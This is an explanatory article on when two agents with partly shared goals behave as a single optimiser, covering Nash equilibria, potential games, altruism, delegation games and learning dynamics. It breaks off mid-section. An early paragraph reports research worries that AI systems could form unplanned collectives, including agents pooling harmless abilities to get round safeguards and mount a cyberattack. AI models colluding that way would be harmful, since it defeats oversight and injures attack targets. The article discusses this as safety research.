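# When two agents with partly shared goals behave as one optimiser

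## What does it mean for two agents to behave as one optimiser?

In game theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses actions to serve a goal, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. An optimiser is an agent or process that makes some quantity as large as it can. Two agents behave as one optimiser when an observer can describe their combined actions as the pursuit of a single goal. Newspapers describe a whole country this way when they write that France wants lower tariffs, although few people in France have a view on tariffs. Such descriptions are often useful but sometimes misleading. The hard cases are those where the agents' goals only partly overlap, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

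This question has practical importance for AI safety researchers. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) starts from the worry that several simple AI systems might join, without anyone planning it, into a collective with goals and abilities that none of them has alone. Someone who inspected each system separately would then miss the collective's goals. One of the paper's examples is a group of agents that pool individually harmless abilities to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) discusses a similar prospect as one possible route to AI that outperforms large human organisations. AI agents could form "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose picture of the world and aims differ from those of their members. Somebody might build such a group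 on purpose, or it might grow out of a market in AI services. These arguments are about what could happen, and they leave open how to recognise such a collective. That question first arises with two agents, and much of the difficulty is already present in that case.

### One game with three equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions (*From Optimality to Equilibrium*, lecture slides from the University of British Columbia). This function is the player's objective, also called its utility or payoff, and the player tends to choose whatever raises it. In some games, all players get the same payoff in every outcome, so their only problem is to coordinate. In others, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Games with partly shared objectives lie between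 these, with players ranking some outcomes alike and others differently.

The standard small example is Battle of the Sexes. Two players, Ann and Bob, want to spend the evening together, and each must choose between the opera and the football without talking to the other. Ann prefers the opera and Bob prefers the football, but each would rather attend the other's favourite together than their own alone. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

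| | Bob: opera | Bob: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A best response is the action that is best for one agent, given what the other does. If Bob goes to the opera, Ann's best response is the opera, which gives her 2 instead of 0. If Bob goes to the football, her best response is the football, which gives her 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so neither agent can gain by switching alone. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to go to the opera, and also for both to go to the football.

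In the third equilibrium, the players choose at random, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Computing Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, find it by asking when a player would be willing to randomise. If Bob goes to the opera with probability *p*, Ann expects 2*p* from the opera and 1 − *p* from the football. She would simply choose the larger, so she randomises only if 2*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/3. The same reasoning from Bob's side has Ann going to the opera with probability 2/3. Oddly, each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. Each goes to their own favourite two times in three, so they meet with probability 2/9 at the opera and 2/9 at the football, and miss each other more often than they meet. Each expects a payoff of only 2/3.

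The two players' payoffs add up to 3 if they meet in either way, but only 4/3 in the mixed equilibrium. In all three cases, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The same two agents, with their goals unchanged, can therefore reach the highest total available or fall far short of it, and the payoff table does not determine which.

Economists can criticise the mixed equilibrium without adding the two agents' payoffs together. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Both ways of meeting are Pareto optimal, but the mixed equilibrium is not, because it gives each agent only 2/3, while Ann would get 1 even if they met at the football and Bob would get 1 even if they met at the opera.

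UBC compares maximising a pair's total payoff to maximising revenue without knowing which currency each agent's payoff is in. Multiplying all of Ann's payoffs by ten changes no best response or equilibrium, because she still ranks her options as before. But the total becomes 21 at the opera and 12 at the football, where earlier the two tied at 3. A single mind that maximised the total would go from indifference to preferring the opera, although neither Ann nor Bob would behave differently. Any claim that a pair maximises its total payoff therefore has to be stated in particular units. The examples below keep the original ones.

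### Outcome, path and counterfactual

A joint objective is a single function of both agents' actions, such as their total payoff, that the pair supposedly maximises. Suppose someone says that Ann and Bob behave like a single optimiser of their total payoff. That could mean several things, and it is easy to offer evidence for one of them and conclude another.

The weakest is the **outcome claim**, that the pair ends at a maximum of the stated joint objective. It leaves open how the pair got there. If Ann and Bob both turn up at the opera, the claim is true of the total, even if a friend drove them both there or each tossed a coin and they got lucky.

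The **path claim** is that whenever one agent makes a move that improves its own payoff, the move also raises the stated joint objective. This holds for the total payoff as long as Ann and Bob make definite choices and revise them one at a time. If they start from a missed meeting, whoever switches gains, and the total rises from 0 to 3. The claim can fail once they randomise. Suppose Ann goes to the football every week, while Bob goes to the opera with probability 0.4 and to the football with probability 0.6. They meet 60% of the time, and the total averages 1.8. Ann averages 0.6 and would average 0.8 at the opera, so she switches. Now they meet only 40% of the time, and the total drops to 1.2. Bob notices that Ann is always at the opera and starts going there every week, which raises the total to 3. The pair finished at the maximum, so the outcome claim is true, but Ann's switch lowered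 the total, so the path claim is false of the total. Some other function might still rise at both steps. Game theorists call a function that rises with every self-improving move a potential function.

The **counterfactual claim** is that the same joint objective still predicts the pair's behaviour after someone changes the pair's situation or one of its members. Suppose Ann and Bob have settled into going to the opera, and the football stadium then offers couples a free dinner worth 2 to each of them. Meeting at the football is now worth 3 to Ann and 4 to Bob, a total of 7, compared with 3 at the opera. A single optimiser of the total would switch to the football at once. If Ann and Bob each only respond to what the other is doing, they will keep going to the opera, because whoever went to the football alone would get 0. Maximising the total therefore fails to predict their behaviour after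 the offer, even though it fitted where they had settled before it and, for definite choices made one at a time, every step that led them there.

Each claim is stronger than the last. The path claim covers every step on the way to the resting place as well as the resting place itself, and the counterfactual claim also covers situations that nobody has looked at yet. Evidence for the steps does not by itself establish the resting place, since a climber who only ever goes uphill can end on the lower of two hills. The counterfactual claim bears most directly on agency. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that any notion of goal-directedness requires asking what the supposed agent would have done differently to reach its goal if its circumstances had been different. By that standard, an outcome or even a whole path that matches a single optimiser's is evidence of agency but does not establish it.

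### Why "the pair maximises something" is empty

All three claims refer to a *stated* joint objective. If the objective did not have to be stated, the claims would mean only that the pair maximises some function, which is true of every pair whatever it does.

Suppose Ann goes to the opera and Bob to the football, the outcome they both like least. They have still maximised the function that equals 1 if exactly this happens and 0 otherwise. Such a function exists for any outcome, so an observer who is free to pick the function afterwards can never be wrong in saying that two agents maximised it. A function with the same value everywhere also works, because every possible behaviour maximises it. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any variable in a causal model counts as a perfectly rational agent if one assigns it a constant utility. This attribution makes no false predictions, but no informative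 ones either. They connect this with a known result about inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour), which is that behaviour does not in general determine a unique goal.

We can test whether two agents behave as one optimiser by fixing a joint objective first and then checking it against behaviour we didn't use to choose it. The objective is useful when it rules out things the pair might otherwise have done, and the pair then doesn't do them.

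### Predicting a group by treating it as an agent

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) addresses the same problem for single agents by distinguishing three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, one works from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. With the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. With the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. People constantly predict each other's behaviour this way, and they do the same with chess programs, as when they expect the computer not to take a knight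 because it can see that it would lose its rook.

Dennett then asks whether the stance works on everything, and considers the lectern in front of him. One could credit it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. The prediction is accurate but useless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and Dennett chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The constant function raised the same problem. By contrast, in a chess position with many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, the stance rules out most of the possibilities, even if it can't pick out the one move the opponent will make. Dennett insists that although anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, how well it would predict if adopted is a matter of fact.

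Nothing in the method limits it to one body or one brain. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, applies it to groups. Kulveit works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and "hierarchical agency" is his name for a pattern in which agents consist of other agents, as corporations consist of departments and states of citizens. To decide whether a group is an agent or just several agents in the same place, he asks whether it helps to take the intentional stance towards the whole. An ant colony passes. Someone who credits it with the aims of surviving, growing and protecting its queen may well predict it better than someone who tries to follow the dealings of individual ants. A random crowd fails, because one does better by thinking about individual people and about how bodies move in a confined space. (The post is an edited conversation with the language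 model Claude, which proposed both examples; Kulveit accepted them.)

These verdicts are intuitive, and nobody in the conversation measured a prediction. Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account yet of what separates a real superagent from agents that merely hang around together. He wants a mathematical theory that treats the group and its members as the same kind of object and can express conflicts between them, such as a group gaining agency at its members' expense. He knows of no theory that does this well.

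A reader's reply to Kulveit offers a simple model in which the members pass a test of this kind but the group fails. Two agents each choose heads, tails, or the toss of a fair coin. The reader credits a choice with intent only if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. If both agents toss, each can have intent on its own, because an agent that expects its opponent to predict any fixed choice does best by being unpredictable. The pair cannot have intent, because two tosses produce each of the four possible outcomes a quarter of the time. Under any joint objective, the value of tossing is the average of the values of those outcomes, and some definite pair of choices always does at least as well, so tossing is never the pair's single best choice.

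The same arithmetic applies to Ann and Bob when they randomise. Their mixed equilibrium gives every cell of the table positive probability, so its expected score can equal the maximum only if all four cells score the same. The only joint objectives it maximises are therefore constant. Ann and Bob each respond sensibly to the other, but they are not pursuing a goal together.

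## When do partly shared goals give both agents the same function to climb?

When Ann switched to the opera, the pair's total payoff fell, but the average of another function rose from 1.2 to 1.4, and Ann's own payoff rose by the same 0.2. The function equals 2 if Ann and Bob meet at either place, 1 if each goes alone to their own favourite, and 0 if each goes alone to the other's favourite. Bob's move to the opera then raised the function to 2, and his own payoff rose by the same 0.6.

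Monderer and Shapley set out the theory of such functions in 1996. A function *P* is an **exact potential** if, whenever one agent changes its action and the other stays put, *P* changes by exactly as much as the mover's payoff. For Ann, whose payoff is *u*, this means that

*u*(*x′*, *y*) − *u*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x′*, *y*) − *P*(*x*, *y*)

for any actions *x* and *x′* of hers and any action *y* of Bob's. The same must hold for Bob with the roles exchanged. A **weighted potential** allows each agent its own conversion rate, so Ann's gains might always be ten times the change in *P* while Bob's equal it. This takes care of units: multiplying Ann's payoffs by ten destroys the exact potential but leaves a weighted one. An **ordinal potential** only has to move in the same direction as the mover's payoff. The path claim needs no more than that.

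In *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, Yildiz (2024) writes each agent's payoff in a weighted potential game as the agent's weight times a shared function *P*, plus a term that depends only on what the other agents do. The agent cannot influence that second term, so it chooses as if it cared only about *P*.

A game has an exact potential if and only if the mover's payoff changes sum to zero around every four-step loop in which Ann moves, Bob moves, Ann moves back and Bob moves back. The sum must be zero because *P* works like height on a map, and a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as much as they have descended. For example, if both start at the opera, Ann loses 2 by leaving, Bob gains 2 by following her, Ann loses 1 by going back, and Bob gains 1 by joining her, for a total of zero.

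A small change in payoffs can break the condition. Yildiz gives a game with an exact potential in which two agents each get 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If the second agent instead gets 2 when both defect, the payoff changes around the loop sum to 1, so the game no longer has an exact potential. It has no weighted potential either, because the first agent's two changes still cancel and the second agent's don't. It still has an ordinal potential, since each agent gains by defecting whatever the other does.

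With any of these potentials, a pair with finitely many actions must eventually stop if the agents improve one at a time. Each improvement raises *P*, so the pair can never return to an earlier outcome and will run out of new ones. It stops at a Nash equilibrium in definite choices, which may not be the highest peak of *P*. The stadium's free dinner left Ann and Bob at a lower peak, because their potential was 2 for meeting at the opera, where they stayed, and 4 for meeting at the football.

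### The part of a game that goes round in circles

Most games have no exact potential, but every finite game has a part that does. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) draw a game as a network. Each outcome is a point, a line joins two outcomes if one agent acting alone can move between them, and the number on the line is that agent's gain from the move. They prove that any finite game splits in exactly one way into three games whose payoffs add up to those of the original.

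The nonstrategic part consists of payoffs that depend only on the other agents' actions, so it puts zero on every line. The potential part contains the gains that come from differences in height. The harmonic part contains the remaining gains, which circulate, so at every outcome the total on the arrows pointing in equals the total on the arrows pointing out. With two agents, the potential part is close to the average of their payoffs and the harmonic part is close to half the difference, after an adjustment that keeps nonstrategic payoffs out of both.

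Matching pennies is a purely cyclic, or harmonic, game. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. The loser can always gain 2 by turning their coin over, which makes the other player the loser. Four such turns bring the coins back to where they started, with gains that sum to 8. Because each turn gains the same 2 in the same direction around the loop, the best-fitting potential is flat. Candogan and colleagues show that harmonic games almost never have an equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice, but that it is always an equilibrium for every player to pick among all their actions with equal probability.

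When each agent has two actions, the split is easy to do by hand, because the harmonic part of each step is the sum of the gains around the loop divided by four. In Yildiz's altered game the loop sums to 1, so the harmonic part is only 1/4 per step, while the gains from defecting are 1 or 2. Subtracting the harmonic part leaves a potential of 0 when both cooperate, 0.75 or 1.25 when one defects, and 2.5 when both do. The game is almost a potential game, and the pair behaves as it would in one.

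Larger games have much more room for cycling. Two agents with two actions each have eight payoffs between them, which split into four nonstrategic dimensions, three potential dimensions and one cycling dimension. With ten actions each, the numbers are 20, 99 and 81. An exact potential then requires 81 independent quantities to be zero, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But if every payoff is within *e* of the corresponding payoff in a potential game, then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no agent in the real game could gain more than 2*e* by switching actions. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same split to measure how much of a game's incentives a potential captures. The measure is zero exactly when the game is harmonic.

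### Climbing together to the worst total

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 if the other defects (1 instead of 0). These payoffs are the same for both agents, so the gains and losses around the loop sum to zero and the game has an exact potential. If the potential is 0 at mutual cooperation, it is 2 when exactly one agent defects and 3 when both do, while the total payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2. Each agent's self-interested moves raise the potential, and the pair ends at its only peak, where the total payoff is lowest. The outcome claim and the path claim are therefore both true of the potential and both false of the total payoff.

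The nonstrategic part of the payoffs explains this. Each agent's payoff is the potential plus a nonstrategic part, which is 3 if the other agent cooperates and −2 if the other defects. Defecting therefore lowers the nonstrategic part of the other agent's payoff by 5, but this loss doesn't affect the other agent's choice because that agent can't change it. If the nonstrategic part is removed, so that both agents receive only the potential, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a game of pure common interest in which mutual defection is the best outcome for both. Every gain from switching stays the same, so someone who could only watch which moves the agents make and refuse could not tell the two games apart.

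Candogan and colleagues generalise this point. Changing only the nonstrategic part of a game does not move its equilibria but can alter which outcomes are efficient, and a suitable change makes the equilibria exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes. The existence of a common function to climb depends on how each agent's payoff responds to its own moves. The pair's welfare also depends on how each agent's moves affect the other's payoff, so finding the function does not establish whether climbing it benefits either agent.

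### Adding concern for the other

One remedy is to have each agent maximise its own payoff plus *a* times the other's, where *a* runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (equal concern for both).

If the other cooperates, an agent scores 3 + 3*a* by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it cooperates if *a* is above 2/3. If the other defects, the agent scores 5*a* by cooperating and 1 + *a* by defecting, so it cooperates if *a* is above 1/4. That gives three ranges:

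- Below 1/4, both agents defect whatever the other does, and the total payoff is 2.
- Between 1/4 and 2/3, each wants to do the opposite of the other. In the equilibria with definite choices exactly one of them defects, and the total is 5.
- Above 2/3, both cooperate whatever the other does, and the total is 6.

Concern therefore has no effect until it reaches 1/4, and then most of the benefit comes at once. In the middle range, the two agents care about each other equally, but one gets 5 and the other nothing, and their concern does not settle who gets which. With *a* at 1/2, the defector scores its situation at 5 and the cooperator scores its own at 2.5, so both want to be the defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a problem like Ann and Bob's. There is also an equilibrium in which each chooses at random, cooperating two times in three, so both defect one time in nine.

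The common function changes smoothly as *a* varies. Its value is 0 if both agents cooperate, 2 − 3*a* if one defects and 3 − 7*a* if both do.

| Concern *a* | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

In the bottom row, the function is the total payoff minus 6. Each row in between is a weighted average of the top and bottom rows. The same holds for any game with an exact potential, where mutual concern of *a* gives a new potential equal to (1 − *a*) times the old one plus *a* times the total payoff. Two agents with partly shared goals can therefore climb the same function, in which the total payoff has weight *a*.

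### When more concern makes things worse

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more overlap never hurts, at least for definite choices, but *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows that this isn't true of all games. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. The paper counts only the agents' real costs, not any pain an agent feels on another's behalf. When there are two agents and the total cost is the sum of their costs, its altruism parameter is the *a* used above.

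The clearest bad case is cost sharing, where everyone who uses a facility splits its price equally. Suppose two agents can use a facility that costs 1 or another that costs 4, and both are using the expensive one and paying 2 each. An agent that left for the cheap one would save 1, but the other's bill would rise by 2. If *a* is 1/2, the agent counts half of that increase, which cancels its saving. So it stays, and so does the other, and they pay 4 in total when sharing the cheap facility would cost them 1. Selfish agents would leave, because without altruism they stay only if the expensive facility costs no more than 2. For two agents, the price of anarchy in such games is 2/(1 − *a*), which grows without limit as *a* approaches 1.

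Whether concern helps depends on the class of game. The cost-sharing row in this table is for two agents. The other rows cover any number of agents with equal concern, so a particular pair may do better than those figures.

| Class of game | Price of anarchy | No concern | Full concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing, two agents | 2/(1 − *a*) | 2 | no limit |
| Linear congestion (delay on each road grows in proportion to traffic, plus a constant) | (5 + 4*a*)/(2 + *a*) | 2.5 | 3 |
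| Valid utility games (each extra resource adds less to the total) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion where everyone picks one road from the same list, definite choices | 4/(3 + *a*) | 1.33 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues credit both congestion formulas to Caragiannis and co-authors, and extend the first to agents who differ in their concern for others. The guarantee is weaker for such a group, with an upper bound of 7 if some agents are fully altruistic and others fully selfish.

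A two-agent example explains the flat row for valid utility games. The total is the number of resources in use. The first agent must use resource 1 or resource 2, and the second can use resource 1 or nothing. If the first uses resource 1 and the second uses nothing, the total is 1. It would be 2 if the first switched to resource 2 and the second took resource 1. But either move alone leaves the total at 1, so even an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to make it.

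The last row improves only when the agents make definite choices rather than random ones. Suppose two agents choose between two roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of agents on it. If both toss a coin, their expected total delay is 3, but it would be 2 if they took different roads. Tossing is an equilibrium at every level of concern for each other.

An altruist turns down moves that would help itself but hurt the other agent, so more outcomes become stable, some bad and some good. The *price of stability* compares the best equilibrium, rather than the worst, with the optimum. Chen and colleagues prove that it is at most 2/(1 + *a*) in linear congestion games and 1.5 − 0.5*a* in cost sharing between two agents, so both guarantees improve as concern for the other agent grows. More overlap in goals improves the best equilibrium but sometimes worsens the worst, so it matters more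 which one the agents reach.

### Separating alignment from capability

A pair may do badly because their goals conflict or because they failed to find an outcome that suits both. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, try to measure these two causes separately. In a delegation game, each person (the principal) hands their decisions to a machine (the agent), and the machines play against each other. The principals can lose out because a machine's goal differs from its principal's or the machine pursues its goal badly, and also because the machines have different goals from each other or cooperate badly.

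Their opening example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway worth 6 and a beachfront road worth 2. If both take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3. They would average 4 if they split up, and 6 if both could have their favourite outcome, which is impossible. Of the 3-point gap between 6 and what they get, 1 point comes from failing to reach the best available outcome and 2 from the conflict between their goals.

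To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues first standardise every payoff function by subtracting a constant and dividing by the function's overall size. They then define four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

- *Individual alignment* is 1 minus half the distance between a principal's and its agent's standardised payoffs. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- *Individual capability* tells how well an agent responds to what the others do, on a scale from its worst available response to its best.
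- *Collective alignment* is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's standardised payoffs and a standardised version of the total, with more weight on agents that have more at stake.
- *Collective capability* is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome that the agents manage to close together. If the agents respond imperfectly, the starting point is the worst outcome consistent with their imperfection.

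Alignment depends on the game, and capability depends on how the agents play it, so any of the four quantities can take any value while the other three stay fixed.

Using the standardisation from their experiments, which centres payoffs on their mean and divides by Euclidean length, we calculate a collective alignment of 0 for matching pennies, about 0.08 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 0.57 for Battle of the Sexes. The Prisoner's Dilemma has an exact potential but almost no collective alignment. If each agent's payoff is replaced with the potential, the score rises to 1, although every incentive to switch stays the same. Collective alignment and having a potential are therefore different properties, and anyone who calls two agents "aligned" ought to specify which one they mean.

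High collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two perfectly controlled, perfectly rational agents can have collective alignment arbitrarily close to 1 and still be in a game whose only equilibrium loses nearly everything. The Traveller's Dilemma, an older puzzle, is a similar game. Two travellers each claim a whole number of coins from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 extra and the higher claimant gets 2 less. Both want the lower claim to be high, and their interests conflict only over this 2-coin adjustment. But if both claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99 instead, and the undercutting continues down to 2. Raising the maximum claim makes their interests even more alike, but the equilibrium remains at 2.

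The main theorem bounds how far the principals fall short of their best possible average. In the simplest case, where every agent's payoffs are on the same scale relative to its principal's, the shortfall is at most

(4*K*/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ(1 − *IA*ᵢ) + *r* [(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w*₀)].

Here *n* is the number of principals, *m*ᵢ is how much principal *i* has at stake, *IA* is individual alignment and *CC* is collective capability. The constant *K* depends on how one measures distance, and *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. *w*\* is the agents' best possible average, *w*₀ is the average at their worst equilibrium, and *w*ₑ is the worst they can do given their individual mistakes. The sum on the left is the loss from agents wanting the wrong things. In the square brackets, the first difference is the loss from their mistakes and the second is the loss from failing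 to cooperate. A separate bound uses collective alignment to limit the gap between the average if everyone got their favourite outcome and the best average available. For Ann and Bob that gap is 0.5 (2 against 1.5), and the bound is about 0.71.

The condition about scale matters even when each machine is perfectly aligned with its principal. Suppose Ann's machine has exactly her preferences but multiplies her payoffs by ten, while Bob's machine leaves his unchanged. If the machines cooperate perfectly to maximise the sum of their own payoffs, the rescaling makes them choose the opera every time. That is Pareto optimal for Ann and Bob, but it in effect gives Ann's wishes more weight than Bob's, which nobody chose.

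In simulations on small random games, Sourbut and colleagues varied each of four measures in turn, holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. When they tried to estimate the measures from observed play, alignment was much easier to recover than capability. Judging capability requires knowing what better or worse play would have achieved, and agents of fixed ability may never show this.

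### One member who cares can be enough

Two agents can climb the same function even when only one of them cares about the other. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1974 that a selfish child will act in the interest of the whole family if a caring parent hands out money afterwards. This is the Rotten Kid theorem. Suppose the parent has an income of 10 and the child 2, and the parent always tops up the child until both have the same. Each ends up with 6. If the child gives up 1 of its own income to raise the parent's by 3, the family's total rises from 12 to 14 and each ends up with 7. A selfish child would therefore make the sacrifice, and the pair behaves as one maximiser of family income.

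Theodore Bergstrom's *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989) sets out the conditions under which a parent's transfers line up a child's interest with the family's. The parent has to move last and must be giving the child something. If the child has more than the parent and the parent can't take money away, the child has nothing to gain from enriching the family. The parent must also want every member to be better off when the family as a whole has more to share. The most restrictive condition is that an extra unit of money must add the same amount of utility for every member, whatever actions they have taken. That amount may change with their actions, as long as it stays equal across members. Long working hours can break this condition if they leave the child too little free time to enjoy money. The transfers then no longer align the child's interest with the family's, and the child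 may work less than would be best for both.

### Choosing payoffs to serve a global goal

Engineers who build the agents can choose their payoffs. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, start from a global function *G* and ask what each learning program should maximise so that *G* ends up high. They require that any move that improves an agent's own payoff also improves *G*, and call such a system *factored*. In the terms used above, *G* has to be an ordinal potential.

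Rewarding every agent with *G* is the obvious solution, and Wolpert and Tumer agree that it is factored, but they argue that it works badly in large systems. An agent has to learn from experience which of its actions help, and if hundreds of others also affect *G*, the changes they cause obscure its own contribution. They compare this to stock options, which motivate staff better in a small company than in a large one, where hardly anyone can see how their own work affects the share price.

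Their alternative is to reward each agent with *G* minus a term that depends only on the other agents' actions. When an agent switches actions, its reward then changes by the same amount as *G*, so *G* is an exact potential. A well-chosen term also removes much of the noise. In the *Wonderful Life Utility*, the term is the value *G* would have had if the agent's action were replaced by some fixed one. If the fixed action is doing nothing, the reward is the difference the agent's presence makes to *G*.

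For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the total payoff as *G* and defection as the fixed action, an agent that defects gets 0. An agent that cooperates gets 6 − 5 = 1 if the other cooperates and 5 − 2 = 3 if the other defects. Cooperating is now better in both cases, even if neither agent cares about the other.

Wolpert and Tumer calculate that, under fairly mild approximations, the best thing to subtract is the average *G* over the actions the agent might have taken. They call the result the *Aristocrat Utility*. The definition is circular, because rewarding an agent this way changes how it acts, which changes the average. A workable approximation is to replace the agent's action with its average action, and they report that in practice this almost always does better than replacing the action with nothing. In their test problem, each agent picks a night of the week to go to a bar,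 which is enjoyable only when it is neither empty nor crowded. Their earlier work on this problem found that Wonderful Life payoffs did better than rewarding everyone with *G* by orders of magnitude. Those collectives were large, whereas a pair has little of this noise. For two agents, the main attraction is that the designer can choose the function they climb.

Designers often work with agents whose goals someone else has set. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) study what can be achieved just by redistributing the existing payoffs. They use a Prisoner's Dilemma with degrees of cooperation, where each agent picks a number between 0 (defect) and 1 (cooperate). An agent that picks *x* when the other picks *y* has a loss of *x*² + (1 − *y*)². Selfish agents both choose 0, although both would be better off at 1/2. If each agent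 adds *a* times the other's loss to its own, both choose *a*/(1 + *a*). Unlike the two-action version, this game has no threshold that *a* must reach, so even a small *a* makes both agents better off.

The redistribution that Kwon and colleagues study is more flexible, since each agent can pass on a different share of its loss. Suppose the first agent hands a share *p* to the second, and the second hands a share *q* to the first. The weight each agent places on the other's loss, as a fraction of its total weight, is then *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*) for the first and *p*/(1 + *p* − *q*) for the second. Both fractions are below 1/2 if *p* + *q* is less than 1 and above 1/2 if it is more than 1, so no division of the losses can give one agent 0.8 and the other 0.2. Kwon and colleagues prove that every combination becomes possible if agents may ignore part of a loss instead of passing it on.

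Redistributing losses works only if the agents' goals differ but overlap. If both agents have the same objective, any weighted average is that same objective, so the designer can't steer them to a different outcome. In a zero-sum game where one agent's loss is *xy* and the other's is −*xy*, no redistribution makes the agents' gradient steps move towards the equilibrium.

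## Where do two agents settle when each pulls towards its own goal?

Suppose one agent controls *x* and the other controls *y* in a zero-sum game with losses *xy* and −*xy*. When both variables are zero, neither agent can gain by moving alone. But if they start anywhere else and each takes tiny steps down its own loss, they circle that point and get no closer to it. A game's equilibria are therefore only places where the pair could stay, and working out whether it reaches one requires dynamical systems theory, because that depends on how the agents adjust to each other.

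### States, updates and basins

*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) describes a dynamical system as a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes. For two agents, the **joint state** is what both are currently doing, and the **update rule** determines the next joint state. A **fixed point** is a joint state that the rule leaves unchanged. An **attractor** is a state or cycle to which nearby joint behaviour returns, and its **basin** is the set of starting points that lead to it.

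Suppose Ann and Bob go out every week and take turns revising their plans, each choosing the best response to where the other last went. Both going to the opera is a fixed point, as is both going to the football. If Ann revises first, she goes wherever Bob was, so the opera's basin consists of the two joint states in which Bob starts there. If Bob revises first, the outcome depends on where Ann starts. Their mixed equilibrium is also a fixed point, but it is not an attractor. If Bob's chance of going to the opera rises from 1/3 to 0.34, Ann's best response is to go there every time, and Bob then joins her.

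Another attractor, a cycle, appears if Ann and Bob revise their choices at the same time. After a missed meeting, Ann goes where Bob was and Bob goes where Ann was, so they miss each other every week. Their payoffs and potential function haven't changed, but a pair that climbs a potential is only certain to stop if the agents improve one at a time.

Meeting every week and missing each other every week are both examples of a **joint behavioural regime**, a lasting pattern in the behaviour of two interacting agents. A regime can end suddenly even if circumstances change gradually. Suppose Ann and Bob are meeting at the opera, and the stadium starts paying a bonus to everyone who attends the football, alone or not, and raises it a little each week. They keep meeting at the opera while the bonus is below 1, because Bob gets 1 there. Once it passes 1, Bob leaves and Ann follows him. Mathematicians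 call such a change in the set of attractors a bifurcation. If the stadium then withdraws the bonus, Ann and Bob keep going to the football, because meeting there was already a fixed point before the bonus began.

### One estimate, two targets

*Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) studies two agents that take turns rewriting a shared estimate. Each agent is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its prompt contains examples of inputs and outputs, and its target is the list of coefficients that fits those examples. It has been trained to move any estimate it receives one step towards that target. The networks do not change during the exchange.

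Let *w* be the estimate after the first agent's turn and *u* the estimate after the second's, with targets *w*\* and *u*\*. The update rule is

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ − *ηA*(*u*ₜ − *w*\*)

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ₊₁ − *ηB*(*w*ₜ₊₁ − *u*\*).

Here *η* is the step size, and *A* and *B* measure how strongly each of the two agents corrects an error. If the estimate is a single number, so are *A* and *B*. If it has several coordinates, *A* and *B* are matrices that depend on the examples in each agent's prompt, and an agent can correct errors strongly in some directions and weakly in others.

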